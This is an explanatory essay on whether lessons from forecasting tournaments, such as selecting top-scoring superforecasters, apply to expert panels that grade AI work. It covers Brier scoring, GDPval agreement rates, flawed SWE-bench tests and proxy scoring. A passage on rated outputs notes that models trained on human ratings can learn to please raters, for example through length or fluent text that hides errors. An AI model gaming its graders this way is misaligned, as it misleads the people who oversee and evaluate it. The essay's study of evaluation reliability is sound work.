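# How far lessons from forecasting tournaments apply to panels that grade AI work

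## Forecasting tournaments, grading panels and the argument that links them

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for future events, and the organizers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. A panel that grades AI work is a group of people who judge how good an AI system's output is, such as a legal memo or a teaching video, or which of two versions is better. AI developers use the grades to compare models and to build automated graders that imitate the human ones.

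Forecasting tournaments and grading panels both collect several people's judgments about something uncertain and combine them into one answer. In a well-known result from tournament research, a small group of people with the best past scores made better combined forecasts than a crowd about three times its size. Designers of grading panels now cite this research when they argue for a handful of outstanding experts over a large pool of ordinary raters. The inference may be right for some panels, but it depends on several conditions that the tournament's organizers worked to create and that a grading panel does not automatically meet.

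### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

The result comes from a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock had reported on about 29,000 predictions by 284 subject-matter experts, who struggled to beat even simple statistical models (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). The National Academy of Sciences then published a report urging the intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts, and IARPA responded with a contest between five university-based research groups. Each recruited its own forecasters and chose its own methods for collecting and combining their probabilities.

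The intelligence community selected the questions. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, give examples such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by September 30, 2011, and whether the price of Brent crude oil futures would pass $115 a barrel by a given date. Each question had a deadline and a test that left little room for dispute. A question's resolution is the moment its outcome is determined. According to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers also kept to questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so that skill could make a difference.

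The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political-knowledge tests. In the first two seasons, the project's best combined daily forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of cases.

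As part of its strategy, the project ended each season by inviting the forecasters who had finished in the top 2% of their experimental group to be "superforecasters" in the next season. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) call them elite forecasters in *Crowd Prediction Systems*. The ranking used only measured results, so professional credentials did not affect who qualified. Superforecasters kept the status unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the larger crowd.

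When the project informally surveyed experts about the plan, some dismissed it ("Expect nothing. Your lucky 'supers' will soon regress toward the mean"), while others expected past performance to be the best guide to future performance. Tetlock and colleagues found no regression toward the mean from one year to the next, and Kokotajlo puts the share of superforecasters who kept their status the following year at roughly 70%. Superforecasters have since become the human benchmark for AI forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute now rates several AI models level with them, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that comparison because the human scores in it date from 2024.

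### Scoring a forecast

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The tournament added up the squared differences for every possible answer, so a score on a yes-or-no question runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

Mellers and colleagues work through one forecast. Someone gives an event a 75% chance, which leaves 25% for the event not happening, and it happens:

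(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

If the event had not happened, each distance would have been 0.75 and the score 1.125, nine times as bad. A forecaster who says 50% gets 0.5 either way. Some papers count only the "yes" half of the sum. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with data from the same tournament. On its scale the forecast above scores 0.0625, so a reader should check the scale before comparing scores across papers.

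Squaring has a useful consequence. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. The expected score is

2[*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²]

and its derivative with respect to *q* is 4(*q* − *p*), which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Honest reporting therefore gives the best expected score. If *p* is 75%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.375. Bluffing up to 90% raises it to 0.42, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.5, no better than saying 50%. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. It matters for what follows, because a ranking of forecasters is only worth having if people can't climb it by exaggerating.

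A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, their 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. The expected score for such a forecaster simplifies to 2*p*(1 − *p*). Always forecasting 80% would therefore give an expected score of 0.32, which Kokotajlo describes as roughly the middle of the field in this tournament.

### Elite forecasters against a larger crowd

By its fourth season, the Good Judgment Project had enough elite forecasters to run both a prediction poll and a prediction market with them, alongside the same two systems for everyone else. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. The project's poll forecasters worked in teams and could share information with their teammates, but each gave a separate forecast. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability.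 The project's contracts paid $100 in play money, so a price of $30 meant a 30% chance.

Atanasov and colleagues compared the four groups on the season's 136 resolved questions:

| System | Elite forecasters | Other forecasters | Elite advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team polls | 0.156 (139 people) | 0.203 (430 people) | 23% |
| Markets | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) | 20% |

These are Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale for each group's combined forecast, not for its typical member. Across both systems, the elite groups did better by 0.045, with a standard error of 0.010. Polls beat markets by only 0.015, which could be due to chance. The poll figures come from a formula that gives better forecasters more weight and pushes the average away from 50%, but the elite advantage does not depend on it. A plain average of the elite forecasts beat the larger crowd's forecast even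 when the crowd's forecast used the formula.

The gap of 0.047 corresponds to a gain of roughly three percentage points of justified confidence for the elite groups. A calibrated forecaster who is always 88.5% sure would score about 0.203, and one who is always 91.5% sure would score about 0.156. This conversion is approximate because some questions had several ordered answers, which the scoring treats a little differently. The elite groups' stated probabilities were about as well calibrated as the larger crowd's in the polls. Their advantage came from discrimination, meaning that they gave clearly higher probabilities to the events that happened than to the events that didn't. A grading panel needs a similar skill, since its job is to tell good work from bad.

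The elite crowd also kept its lead when it was much smaller. Atanasov and colleagues recomputed the plain average using only two of the ten elite teams, or 24 to 28 people. The score worsened from 0.166 to 0.176, still far better than the 0.228 for a plain average of more than 300 other forecasters.

The project behind *Crowd Prediction Systems* did not randomly assign elite forecasters to polls or markets. Of the 107 who had already been active as elite forecasters in the third season, 85 chose the polls, and most newly qualified people stayed with the kind of system they came from. The 0.156 and 0.173 in the elite column are therefore weaker evidence about polls against markets than random assignment would have given. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an earlier experiment, with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events, that did assign people at random. It found that team polls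 beat markets once a statistical formula combined the forecasts.

The comparison group is a bigger complication for anyone who wants to copy the selection rule, because about 62% of the other forecasters had joined that same season and had no record. The elite forecasters also had a flattering label and invitations to workshops, and those in polls had each other as teammates. Tetlock and colleagues ask how well the "supers" would have done without the label. Teamwork can't be the whole explanation, because elite traders worked alone in the market and had nearly the same advantage. Still, the tournament tested selection together with several things that came with it.

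### What a grading panel does

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on professional work, shows the procedure at its most careful. The researchers collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, accounting and film editing, and had people from the relevant occupation grade the results on 220 of the tasks. A grader received the original request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and wrote down the reasons. For the main results, the researchers drew three outputs from each model for each task and had three people grade every output against a human professional's version. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

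Each AI output that a panel grades is an item, the counterpart of a question in a tournament. The counterpart of an elite forecaster is harder to find. OpenAI, which ran *GDPval*, required experts to have at least four years in the occupation and a strong résumé, and to complete a video interview, a background check, a training session and a quiz. These are sensible checks on whether a person knows the work, but none is an accuracy record, meaning a set of scores on past items whose right answers later became known.

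Patwardhan and colleagues report that their human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Two graders can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree, the agreement rate doesn't show who was right. The researchers also asked further experts to look at the cases in which GPT-5's work had lost to the human version. In about 23% of those ratings, the expert thought the model's version was better. The outcome of a forecasting question would eventually have shown who was right, but here the researchers had only more opinions, though perhaps better ones.

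Other panels rely on having many raters. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) describes a contest between AI systems that make instructional videos, which used first a crowd and then a small panel of educators. Crowdsourced raters read a description of a learner and a course, watched two videos and picked the one they thought would help that learner more. The organizers turned these choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and rank players by whom they beat. They did not ask the raters for absolute scores on a full rubric, because the raters were not specialists. The best systems then made new videos for a panel of ten secondary-school teachers, principals and university professors, whose ranking decided the contest.

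### The argument in five premises

In recent work, Forum AI, a company that turns expert judgments into automated graders, reasons from forecasting tournaments to grading panels. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) that crowdsourced raters cannot reliably tell whether health advice or an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. They cite superforecasters as evidence that expert judgment does very well when combined with structured methods and regular calibration.

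Forum AI's own selection rule is different, though. Its labelers include tenured scholars and journalists with decades on one beat. Candidates for its panels work through pre-scored and ambiguous cases in exercises "designed not to check whether their answers match ours"; the company looks at how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is. In *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, the company treats a public reputation as a strong signal of expertise and as a safeguard, since well-known people have more to lose by bending to pressure.

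There may be good reasons to run a panel this way. A specialist chosen for knowledge of the item's field can notice things that others miss, and independence from AI companies has value of its own. But these reasons do not come from the tournament, where "elite" meant a top-2% record. On the panel it means professional standing, and whether standing predicts accuracy is a separate empirical question.

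To get from the tournament to a conclusion about panels, one needs something like this:

1. Somebody later scores the judgments against outcomes.
2. Each judge answers enough comparable items for skill to show above luck.
3. Skill carries across items, so that people who did well on past ones will do well on new ones.
4. Judges' errors largely cancel when somebody combines their judgments.
5. Nobody and nothing has shaped the items to look right.

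Therefore, a panel should prefer a few elite graders to many moderately qualified ones.

The season-four tournament came close to satisfying all five premises, largely because its organizers designed it to. The premises play different roles in the argument, so how it fails depends on which one is false.

Identifying elite forecasters by measurement requires outcomes (premise 1), because without them there is no Brier score and no top 2%. Atanasov and colleagues warn that they used questions that could be resolved rigorously in the near future, and Karvetski and colleagues note that most domains have no clear ground truth about whether a judgment was good. If grades are never checked against outcomes, some graders may still be much better than others, but nobody can tell which ones. The organizer falls back on a substitute, such as a CV or how often a grader sides with the majority. The conclusion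 could still be true, but it wouldn't help the organizer choose graders.

Premise 2 concerns the amount of evidence. The average elite forecaster in season four answered more than 70% of the questions (at least 95) and made over five forecasts on each. When records are short, luck largely determines who ranks highest. Suppose 1,000 graders are equally good, each right on 80% of items, and each grades ten items with known answers. The chance of a perfect score is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so about 107 graders will get one. A rule that selects the top 2% will pick 20 of them, who will do no better on average than the other graders on the next batch. The organizer will lose the benefit of a large crowd without gaining more accurate graders.

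Scores also need to be comparable. Tournament forecasters chose from a common list of questions, and researchers can correct for difficulty by comparing each forecast with the crowd's forecast on the same question at the time. If graders see different items and no one makes a similar correction, those with easier items will look more skilled than they are.

Premise 3 is about whether grading skill transfers between fields. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the elite forecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions and a wide array of topics. However, their task was always to put a probability on a dated public event. If skill at grading tax memos, for example, does not carry over to nursing plans, there is no general elite to recruit. Selection could still work within each field, but each field would need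 its own records, and the checked items that might have supported one ranking would have to be split among dozens.

Premise 4 explains why a group can be better than its members. If one forecaster is 20 points too high and another is 20 points too low, their average is right, but if both are 20 points too high, the average is also 20 points too high. Atanasov and colleagues point out that independent errors cancel in the ideal case, and that combining forecasts still helps, though less, when errors tend to go in the same direction.

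Adding graders to a panel does not remove an error they all share, and their agreement makes the error look like a finding. This weakens the case for both large crowds and small elite ones, and it isn't obvious which it weakens more. A large crowd loses much of the benefit of its size. But a few people with the same training may share more blind spots than a mixed crowd does, in which case the best individual graders would not necessarily form the best group. It is also unclear what counts as "few". The smallest elite crowd in the season-four analysis had 24 people, and Atanasov and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, suggest having at least five to ten forecasters available for each question. *GDPval* used three graders per output.

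Forecasters hardly ever have to think about premise 5. A clash in the South China Sea may be hard to predict, but events are not shaped to make the wrong answer attractive. AI outputs can be, because developers often train models on human ratings, and a model can learn whatever raters reward, including qualities other than being right. Karvetski and colleagues examined ratings that people gave during the tournament to forecasters' written reasons for their probabilities. The average rating had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count but only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, although length had essentially no relation to accuracy. Ratings averaged over a forecaster's whole season correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.40. These reasons were written by people trying to predict events rather than by a system trained to please its raters.

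If this premise fails, the others weaken too. A plausible error, meaning a mistake in an output that otherwise reads as competent, tends to mislead many graders in the same direction, so their errors no longer cancel out. Selecting elite graders also becomes less reliable, because someone can build an excellent record on items with obvious faults and still be no better than average at finding faults hidden by fluent text.

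## Whether a grade can ever be checked against an outcome

The argument's first premise is that somebody later scores the judgments against outcomes. The tournament's organizers ensured this by choosing questions with a deadline and a clear test. A grading panel mostly has to grade whatever work AI systems produce. Some items are checked at once, some later, some only in part, and some never.

### Four kinds of item

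A proof written for a computer to check can be verified quickly. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it. If a panel had graded the proof on the day of its release, an organizer could have scored the panel a day later. Experts still had to judge whether the formal statement in Lean expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

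A grade given to code can be checked later if people merge and use the code. Once a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into a project, merges a fix, it becomes part of software that other people run, and a hidden fault may turn up months later as a bug report. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes in a private copy of the code rather than in the live projects.

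That is close to how a forecasting question resolves, except that the question resolves regardless of what forecasters said, while a fix gets used only if a reviewer accepts it. If a reviewer wrongly rejects sound code, usually nothing later exposes the mistake. An accuracy record based on merged code would therefore include a reviewer's false acceptances but few of their false rejections, so an overly strict reviewer would look better than they are.

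Graders can often check only part of a business analysis. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested AI models on 615 questions from business-school cases, classing 276 as objective and 339 as subjective. One task is to value a luxury carmaker at its stock-market launch and work out how the value changes under a sharp currency depreciation and different responses by management. A grader can check the arithmetic but has to judge whether the assumptions behind it are sensible.

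The researchers turned each instructor's written solution into a checklist and had an AI model mark the answers against it. The checklist serves as an answer key, but it is one expert's opinion written down in advance. The score also depends heavily on whether answers earn partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit, but it satisfied every checklist item on only 49.6% of the questions.

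A grader can check whether the cases cited in a legal memo exist, but no later event shows whether the memo weighed the arguments well, since a client can win with a poor memo or lose with a good one. In an extreme example from Patel and colleagues, the model has to write a Supreme Court opinion on a patent settlement between two drug companies and set out a framework for lower courts to apply. Even if a real court had ruled the same way, that wouldn't show that the model's opinion was well reasoned.

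*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that if the true answer were available for every item, nobody would need people to label the items. An organizer can easily score graders on machine-checked proofs but has little reason to hire them for that work, while legal memos require graders whom the organizer can't score. Forecasting avoids this problem because a forecast is useful before the event and can be scored afterward. Among AI outputs, only those that can be checked later share this timing. An organizer could still test graders on items with known answers and trust the best of them with the rest, but this assumes that skill carries over from one kind of item to another (premise 3).

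### When the check itself is wrong

A check is useful for scoring graders only if it is more reliable than they are. Recent audits have found many errors even in software tests, which seem like a safe case.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. An AI system reads the report, changes the code, and succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, partly to remove those whose tests would reject valid solutions.

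The screening missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers re-examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task description never mentioned.

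One task is to change pylint, a tool for analyzing Python code, so that its diagrams show the types programmers have declared. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name appears nowhere in the description, so a programmer who solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what the code does.

The 59.4% applies to the 138 difficult tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set even if the other 362 are all sound. Epoch AI, a research organization, had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid. When maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests, METR found that the tests had rejected a valid fix in only one of 27 tasks. The samples differ, and 27 is a small number, but reviewers probably also disagree about what counts as a valid solution.

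OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline, with final review by a researcher, identified 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, while a team of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

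Tests also make the opposite error and pass wrong solutions. *TestJack* (2026) describes an audit that refuted 61 of 805 passing solutions (7.6%) on SWE-bench Verified and 219 of 751 (29.2%) on SWE-Bench Pro. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 tasks had an official checker that accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, an AI model does the checking, and on 72 of 500 tasks it changed its verdict when given identical input again.

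Suppose an organizer uses an imperfect check to build accuracy records for graders. A grader gives the right verdict on a share *a* of the items, the check is wrong on a share *e*, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. For a yes-or-no verdict, the grader matches the check when both are right or both are wrong, so the grader's measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*)

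If the check is wrong on 10% of items, a grader who is right 90% of the time appears right 82% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time appears right 74% of the time. If the check is wrong on 30%, the two figures are 66% and 62%. The better grader still scores higher on average, but the ten-point gap shrinks to four, and the organizer needs far more items to detect it.

Test errors do more harm when they favor one way of grading than when they are unrelated to it, because they can then reverse a ranking of graders. Tests like the pylint one fail solutions that are correct but unusual, so a grader who recognizes such a solution as correct loses points to one who only looks for similarity to the official answer. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to the 30 leading AI submissions. The new tests rejected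 about 20% of the solutions that the old ones had accepted, and all 30 submissions changed rank. These rankings were of AI systems rather than human graders, but a ranking of graders would depend on the tests in the same way.

### Correctness and quality

Even a perfect check of correctness does not show how good the work is. Alpöge's proof is an extreme case. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that it came without a human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also notes that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. A panel could compare its grade for correctness with the result of those checks, but it would have nothing to compare with a grade for how illuminating the proof is.

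METR measured a similar gap for code. The project maintainers who reviewed the fixes did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real errors. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so the rejection rate may well be out of date.

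To adjust its results, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the same projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. If the original decision to merge counts as the right answer, these well-qualified graders were wrong about a third of the time. But one could equally argue that the graders were right and the projects should have asked for changes before merging.

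The maintainers rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, which suggests that they mostly recognized good work but disagreed about how good a fix had to be to pass. A forecasting question includes a fixed threshold, such as whether Brent crude passes $115 a barrel, so the answer does not depend on who judges it.

### What GDPval's 71% measures

When no outcome is available, organizers usually report how often graders agree. *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, is a useful case for interpreting that figure because its graders were unusually well qualified and had plenty of time.

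Patwardhan and colleagues accepted fewer than 10% of applicants to write the tasks, and those they chose had 14 years of experience on average. They found additional experts from each occupation to grade the outputs. Each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each output, so grading each model took 1,980 comparisons. Each comparison took over an hour, which adds up to about 2,000 hours or more of expert time per model.

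The graders saw the work without labels, but they may sometimes have guessed its source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Besides correctness, structure, style, formatting and relevance could all affect the ranking.

To calculate agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a number *H*: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders who saw the same output, agreement is the average of

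1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

A pair of graders scores 1 if their verdicts match, 0 if they are opposite, and 0.5 if one grader calls a tie and the other has a preference. The average score was 70.8%. The researchers also trained an automated grader to imitate the experts, and it agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

Two graders who toss coins to choose between the human's work and the model's will agree 50% of the time, and two who always declare a tie will agree 100%. Agreement also depends on the work being graded. Patwardhan and colleagues found higher agreement on the work of weaker models, which was easier to distinguish from the human version, so the same graders would seem more reliable on a set of worse outputs.

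It is tempting to read 71% as an accuracy rate. To see why that is a mistake, leave ties aside and suppose that each comparison has one right answer. If two graders are each right with probability *a* and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.71

This equation has two solutions, about 0.82 and 0.18, because graders who are right 82% of the time agree exactly as often as graders who are wrong 82% of the time. The higher number is the common-sense choice for experienced professionals, but the agreement rate alone is not evidence for it.

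Assuming independence is also generous. Without that assumption, 71% agreement shows only that the graders' average accuracy is between 14.5% and 85.5%. In the 29% of comparisons where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, which adds 14.5 points to their average accuracy. In the other 71%, they may both be right every time, both be wrong every time, or anything in between. If both are wrong on 15% of all comparisons, perhaps because the same polished formatting impresses them, their average accuracy is 70.5% rather than 82%.

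Low agreement among graders limits how accurate they can be as a group, but high agreement is little evidence that they are accurate. Harvey and colleagues distinguish reliability, whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, whether it is correct. They warn that annotators can agree while all misreading the concept or following an ambiguous instruction in the same way. They also note that agreement may not mean much when the task is to state a preference. If one accountant cares most about a spreadsheet's layout and another about its formulas, they may disagree without either being wrong.

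### One set of grades, two very different coefficients

Many studies report a coefficient that corrects agreement for chance. The correction can completely change how strong the agreement looks, as it does in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For each criticism, a scientist with expertise in the paper's subfield first decided whether it was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance on a three-level scale and, unless it was insignificant, judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient.

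For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently graded the same criticisms, giving 908 pairs of verdicts. The two scientists agreed on correctness in 85.8% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.28, which is only "fair" by a common convention. Gwet's AC1, another such measure, was 0.82, or "almost perfect".

Both come from the same grades. Because only criticisms that both scientists accepted went on to the comparison of significance ratings, one can work out that there were 743 of those. The agreement rate then implies 36 that both rejected and 129 on which they split. Dividing the 129 as evenly as possible gives this table:

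| | Second scientist: correct | Second scientist: not correct | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First scientist: correct | 743 | 65 | 808 |
| First scientist: not correct | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Total | 807 | 101 | 908 |

Both coefficients have the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and they differ only in what they count as chance. For kappa, chance agreement is what two people would get by handing out verdicts at random at the scientists' own rates. The scientists called about 88.9% of criticisms correct, so chance agreement is 0.889² + 0.111², or about 0.803. Kappa is then (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803), which is 0.28.

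Gwet reasons that when verdicts are this lopsided, graders probably weren't guessing very often. With two categories, chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.889 × 0.111, or about 0.197. The coefficient is then (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197), or 0.82.

Kim and colleagues treat AC1 as the main measure because kappa is known to fall sharply when one category dominates, even if graders rarely disagree. They have a point, since a low kappa doesn't prove that the graders were careless. If only 4% of the criticisms were really incorrect and each scientist independently gave the right verdict 92% of the time, the result would be almost exactly the table above, with its kappa of 0.28.

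For a panel that has to find faults, though, AC1 is too easy to score well on. A grader who marked every criticism "correct" without reading it would agree with a scientist 88.9% of the time, more often than the scientists agreed with each other. That grader's kappa would be 0, but their AC1 would be about 0.88, higher than the scientists' 0.82.

The table's agreement rate for "not correct" verdicts is more useful than either coefficient. When one scientist marked a criticism as incorrect, the other did so only 36% of the time (72 of 201 such verdicts), though that is well above the 11% expected by chance. Agreement may have been low partly because the instructions told them to choose "not correct" if they had even slight doubt, and they had no training or calibration session beforehand. Two scientists with the same view of a criticism could have had different thresholds for doubt.

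The scientists' agreement was lower still on significance, at 59.9%, than on correctness. In the study's best-known result, they rated 60.0% of the criticisms by an AI reviewer using GPT-5.2 as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. On correctness alone, the human reviewer scored higher, by 92.3% to 86.2%. The AI reviewer's lead depends largely on ratings of significance, where the graders agreed least. Random disagreement averages out over hundreds of criticisms, but a shared preference for a certain style of criticism would not, and no outcome is available that could reveal such a preference.

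### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Forecasters also answer some questions that will stay open for decades, but others can be checked sooner. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some of its 172 questions concern the risk of catastrophe by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 questions have known outcomes so far, and the next group will resolve in 2030.

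The objection is correct about the questions that run to 2100. Deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to trust is much like deciding whose grade of a legal memo to trust. But this doesn't help the case for elite graders. The Good Judgment Project's elite forecasters proved themselves on questions that resolved soon, so their record is weak evidence of skill at forecasting to 2100, as it is of skill at grading.

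The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. More and less accurate forecasters held similar views about 2100, so the short-term scores gave no reason to move toward either the worried or the unworried side. Nobody can know yet whether the accurate short-term forecasters are also accurate about the long term. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy on the resolved questions, although the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, and the superforecasters only 9.7%.

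Forecasting still differs from grading in that a well-written question about 2100 will eventually have a definite answer. When the questions that resolve in 2030 are scored, researchers can check whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight. The quality of a legal memo has no date on which it will be settled, so an organizer who wants to score graders has to use something like a proxy score, which compares them with one another.

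## Scoring graders against one another when no outcome arrives

Some forecasting questions take decades to resolve, and others never resolve, such as how many deaths a different policy would have prevented. Researchers have therefore developed several ways of scoring people against one another. Organizers can use these scores to rank judges and find the good ones, or to set judges' pay so that they are careful and honest. A method can work well for one of these purposes and badly for the other.

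### Distance from the consensus

Proxy scoring changes the least about an ordinary tournament. Each forecaster states a probability, and the organizer combines all the probabilities into a consensus and treats it as if it were the outcome. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, define the score as

2(*p* − *c*)²

where *p* is the forecaster's probability and *c* is the consensus. Lower scores are better. The 2 puts the result on the tournament's 0-to-2 scale and has no effect on rankings, so the calculations below leave it out.

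To see why this can find accurate people, suppose an event has a true probability *P* and the consensus is unbiased, meaning that its errors above and below *P* balance out. Ignoring a forecaster's own small effect on the consensus, their expected proxy score is

(*p* − *P*)² + the variance of *c*

and their expected squared error against the outcome is

(*p* − *P*)² + *P*(1 − *P*)

The second term of each expression is the same for everyone, so the two scores rank people in the same order. But if the consensus is ten points too high on average, whoever is also ten points too high gets the best proxy score.

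The score has a similar weakness as a basis for pay. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the consensus they expect, which is their honest opinion only if they expect the consensus to match it on average. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives an example from a simpler scheme that pays people when their labels for a picture match. Someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because few others will know the exact species.

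Similarity scores apply the same idea to yes-or-no judgments. People report ordinary forecasts or verdicts, and the organizer rounds each forecast to a yes or a no. A person's score is their average rate of agreement with everyone else. Ralf Kurvers and his co-authors proposed this as a way to find good judges and did not test it as a way to pay them. If an organizer did pay by similarity, only people who expected most others to share their view would do best by answering honestly.

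### How well consensus scores pick out forecasters

Jens Witkowski and his co-authors, who introduced proxy scoring in 2017, tested it on data from the Good Judgment Project. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, they compared pairs of forecasters, using proxy scores on one set of questions and real accuracy on another. When the first set had 30 questions, the forecaster with the better proxy score was more accurate on the second set in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

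In a later study, Himmelstein and colleagues asked 175 forecasters about 11 events in politics, economics and public health, repeating each question five times at three-week intervals. Proxy scores had a correlation of 0.66 with accuracy on the same questions, but both scores were calculated from the same forecasts. The researchers then split the events into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways, and compared proxy scores on one group with accuracy on the other. The average correlation fell to 0.44.

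Atanasov and Himmelstein found a stronger relationship when they split the questions of 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters into random halves. Closeness to the consensus on one half had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on the other, compared with 0.74 for past accuracy and 0.01 for an advanced degree. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise had no correlation with accuracy. Closeness to the consensus would therefore have been a much better guide than credentials for someone staffing a geopolitical forecasting team without outcomes.

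These forecasters worked alone and competed on real Brier scores, so they had no reason to chase the consensus. The results support using proxy scores to rank people, but they don't show what would happen if people's pay depended on those scores. In the 175-person study, proxy scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones, so they would be more useful for removing careless graders than for finding the best ones.

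Similarity scores had rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.84 with accuracy across several datasets, though again on the same questions.

### A specialist who disagrees

Suppose four graders estimate the chance that a mathematical proof is valid. Three say 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The fourth, a specialist, has noticed a gap in one step and says 0.2. The mean is 0.7, but the proof is invalid.

| Grader | Stated chance of validity | Proxy score (distance from 0.7, squared) | True squared error (distance from 0, squared) |
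| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Specialist | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The specialist has the worst proxy score but the best true score. The third grader has the best proxy score but a true error 16 times the specialist's. If the organizer left each grader's own answer out of the consensus, the specialist's proxy score would worsen to 0.44.

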